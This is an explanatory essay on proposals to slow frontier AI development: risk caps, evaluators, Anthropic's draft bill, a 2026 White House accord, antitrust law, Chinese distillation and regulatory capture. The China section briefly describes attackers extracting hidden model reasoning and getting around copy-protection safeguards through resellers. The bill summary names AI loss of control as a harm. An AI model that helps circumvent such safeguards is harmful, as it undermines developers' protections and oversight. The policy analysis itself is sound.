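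In the long run, the AI Futures Project would like to limit the risk itself, for example by requiring companies to keep the existential risk they cause below 1% a month. A developer that found a safer method could then go faster, which a fixed cap doesn't allow. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, and assessors would have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about enormously. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a subjective standard makes it easier for an incompetent or malicious government to do harm.

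Anthropic has worked with embedded evaluators since September, according to Amodei, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. But for now they check each company only against its own promises. Even a perfect report that a company follows its policy won't reassure a rival much if the policy allows the company to race.

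### Consequences

The table compares the three main proposals with the four requirements.

| Proposal | Limit | Check | Consequence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build others | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | Power to block training or deployment | Frontier developers under American law |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Perplexity and other tests, with no first limit yet | Not specified | Not specified | Any developer that agrees |
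| Larsen and Dean's cap | 15% of computing power for capability research | Independent audits of computing power | None unless it becomes law | Any developer that agrees |

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Its main weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also sets no limit on how fast companies may improve their models.

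Amodei welcomed the accord but wants laws as well. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, he argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Under his fifth principle, the authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and safeguards had not improved to match.

Anthropic has also been lobbying for its own bill, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which draws on a Politico report. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine each company and its models. If they found a risk that a model would cause $1 billion in damage, or kill or injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, they would have to tell the department within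 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the model's release.

That is a real consequence for creating a danger, but it doesn't penalize a developer for going too fast. If a developer kept its new model inside the company and used it to build a stronger one, the judge would have no release to stop. To enforce a waiting period, the law would have to cover internal use, as Amodei's November principles do.

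Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed every rule. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, and has proposed a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban such systems permanently. A ban wouldn't require agreement on how fast development should go, but inspectors would still need to recognise a prohibited system before someone builds it. That is difficult because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

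### American antitrust law

Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, are normally illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

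A court could see an agreement to slow down as a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing to offer customers less than they could. If the court sees it as nothing more than that, Holland & Knight think no safety justification is likely to save it. The Supreme Court set a discouraging precedent in 1978, when it ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers had argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

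An agreement that all companies will slow down carries much more antitrust risk than an agreement to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research, but it wasn't written for agreements to slow development.

Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to companies agreeing on a limit than to their agreeing on how to check it. A company can admit evaluators or publish an audit of its computing power without asking its competitors. Companies can probably also agree on some measurements. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*.

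The simplest way to set the limit itself is a law that applies to every company, since companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt agreements to slow down from antitrust law, and Amodei has suggested government mediation or waivers. Until then, each company can legally adopt a limit alone and hope that others copy it, but a company afraid of falling behind has no assurance beforehand that they will.

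### China and the copying of models

None of these American measures would bind Chinese developers. If those developers continued at full speed, an American slowdown might only change who was in the lead, and American companies would have good reason to resist it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often delay releasing their best models. But the best-funded American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation.

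They also gain from being behind in other ways. They can buy training data more cheaply a few months later, hear about methods that have already worked, or benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. If the leader slows down, those behind lose some of this help.

A rough calculation shows how much of the American lead a cap might use up. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little more than three months. If American companies cut their research computing power to a quarter and Chinese companies didn't cut theirs, the advantage would fall to fourfold, or two doublings, and the lead to about six and a half months. If Chinese companies still recovered half of that by copying, about three months would remain. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such a slowdown would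 use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. But if the cap delayed American companies by a full year, as Larsen and Dean estimate for the intelligence explosion, even a 13-month lead would almost disappear unless Chinese companies slowed down as well.

American companies could protect more of the lead by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers obtain 90% to 99% less data because of its measures. OpenAI says testers who try to recover the hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But copiers can buy access through resellers, and a model that writes software on a customer's computer has to show what it does there. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

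Companies could also wait longer to release finished models. If they held each one for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. But the delay wouldn't slow the companies' internal research, which is what worries Amodei most.

The fourth requirement is hard to meet even within the United States. Google signed the accord in September, but according to Freedom Bunker it released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The accord doesn't limit the pace of releases, so Google didn't break it. But OpenAI and Anthropic can see that at least one strong rival is still moving fast.

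An agreement with China would need ways for each side to check the other's compliance without relying on trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* points to the technology that made nuclear weapons agreements possible, and argues that similar tools could allow both countries to slow automated AI research. Computing power is a natural thing to inspect, but the United Nations publication notes that it is also contested, because some countries already restrict exports of the necessary hardware. Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. This would make it safer for American companies to slow down alone, but it would also give China a reason to suspect that inspectors of its data centres were there to help enforce the restrictions.

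After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit AI development, so neither country has anything to verify yet.

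### Who benefits from the rules

Some critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown because it would keep them in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation designed for companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, argues that a pause by competitors would be convenient for Anthropic, since its billions in revenue would continue to come in.

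Amodei knows that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Some of what he proposes would cost Anthropic money. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies to remain liable even when they follow the rules. But under Anthropic's draft bill, the Department of Commerce would be the only federal agency that could order a company to stop releasing a model.

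A company's motives matter less than how its proposal would work, and even a rule that treats everyone equally can favour the leader. Suppose the leader has a million chips and uses 64% of them for capability research, while a challenger with few customers has 100,000 and uses 90%. The leader uses about seven times as many chips for research. If both are capped at 15%, it uses ten times as many, because the challenger can no longer narrow the gap by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. The leader can also use its spare chips to serve its customers, while the challenger may have no buyers for its spare capacity.

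Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain size or capability. This would give smaller companies a fairer chance to catch up, but more of them would approach the frontier without any restraint, and one could take the lead. A rule could address this by applying to a company only once its models came within, say, six months of the best ones, though somebody would again have to measure that gap.

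Fist, Khan and colleagues propose two relevant tests in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A rule should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries, and it should not create a regulator that people could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Audited disclosure does fairly well on both. It requires a company to reveal how it uses its chips without giving anyone the power to stop it. Outsiders would find the disclosure useful regardless of whether the company that proposed it was worried about safety or about its lead.
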